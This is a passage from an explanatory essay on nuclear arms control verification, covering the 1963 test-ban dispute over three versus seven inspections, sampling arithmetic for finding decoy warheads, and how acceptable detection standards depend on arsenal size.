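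No set of checks will make the classifier perfect, so the parties must decide what risk of missed cheating they can accept. American and Soviet negotiators discussing a ban on all nuclear tests failed to agree on this in early 1963. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty text. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

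A hypothetical example shows the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. Over five years with one secret test a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 27% with three inspections a year and 53% with seven. Neither is close to certainty, but a government that expected about a 50% chance of being caught might decide not to test.

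Some people would demand near certainty for warheads because a single hidden one could destroy a city. Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments find it harder to dismiss the worst case when the possible consequences are worse. If officials assume that every warhead inspectors could have missed does exist, a treaty with a large margin of error may not reassure them much.

Others ask only that inspectors detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear programmes similarly aim for timely detection of significant quantities of diverted material. According to Shea, participants in the Trilateral Initiative informally treated the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as a possible strategic change and used that figure to decide how many items to sample.

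Inspectors must measure far more objects if they want to be able to detect a smaller number of decoys. Suppose a host presents 1,000 objects and the classifier never errs. Inspectors must measure about 260 objects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten decoys, and 950 to have the same chance of finding a single decoy.

It also changes how good the classifier has to be. If inspectors measure all 1,000 objects with a classifier that catches each decoy half the time, a single decoy has a 50% chance of getting through, but ten decoys will all get through only about once in 1,000 attempts. If the host presents one decoy every five months, the classifier will first catch one after ten months on average. These figures would not hold if the host used identical copies of a decoy that the classifier always accepts, so even the more lenient standard requires evidence that no such decoy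 exists.

Near certainty would also require more inspections and more detailed measurements, which would reveal more about the host's weapons. On-site visits posed a similar problem in 1963, because they would have created opportunities for espionage. After three years of joint work, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors "will never be 100 per cent confident".

The more lenient standard is easiest to justify while arsenals are large. At New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, 1% is about 15 warheads, and hiding one would barely change the balance between the United States and Russia. If an arsenal shrank to 100 warheads, 1% would be a single warhead, and the two standards would be the same.
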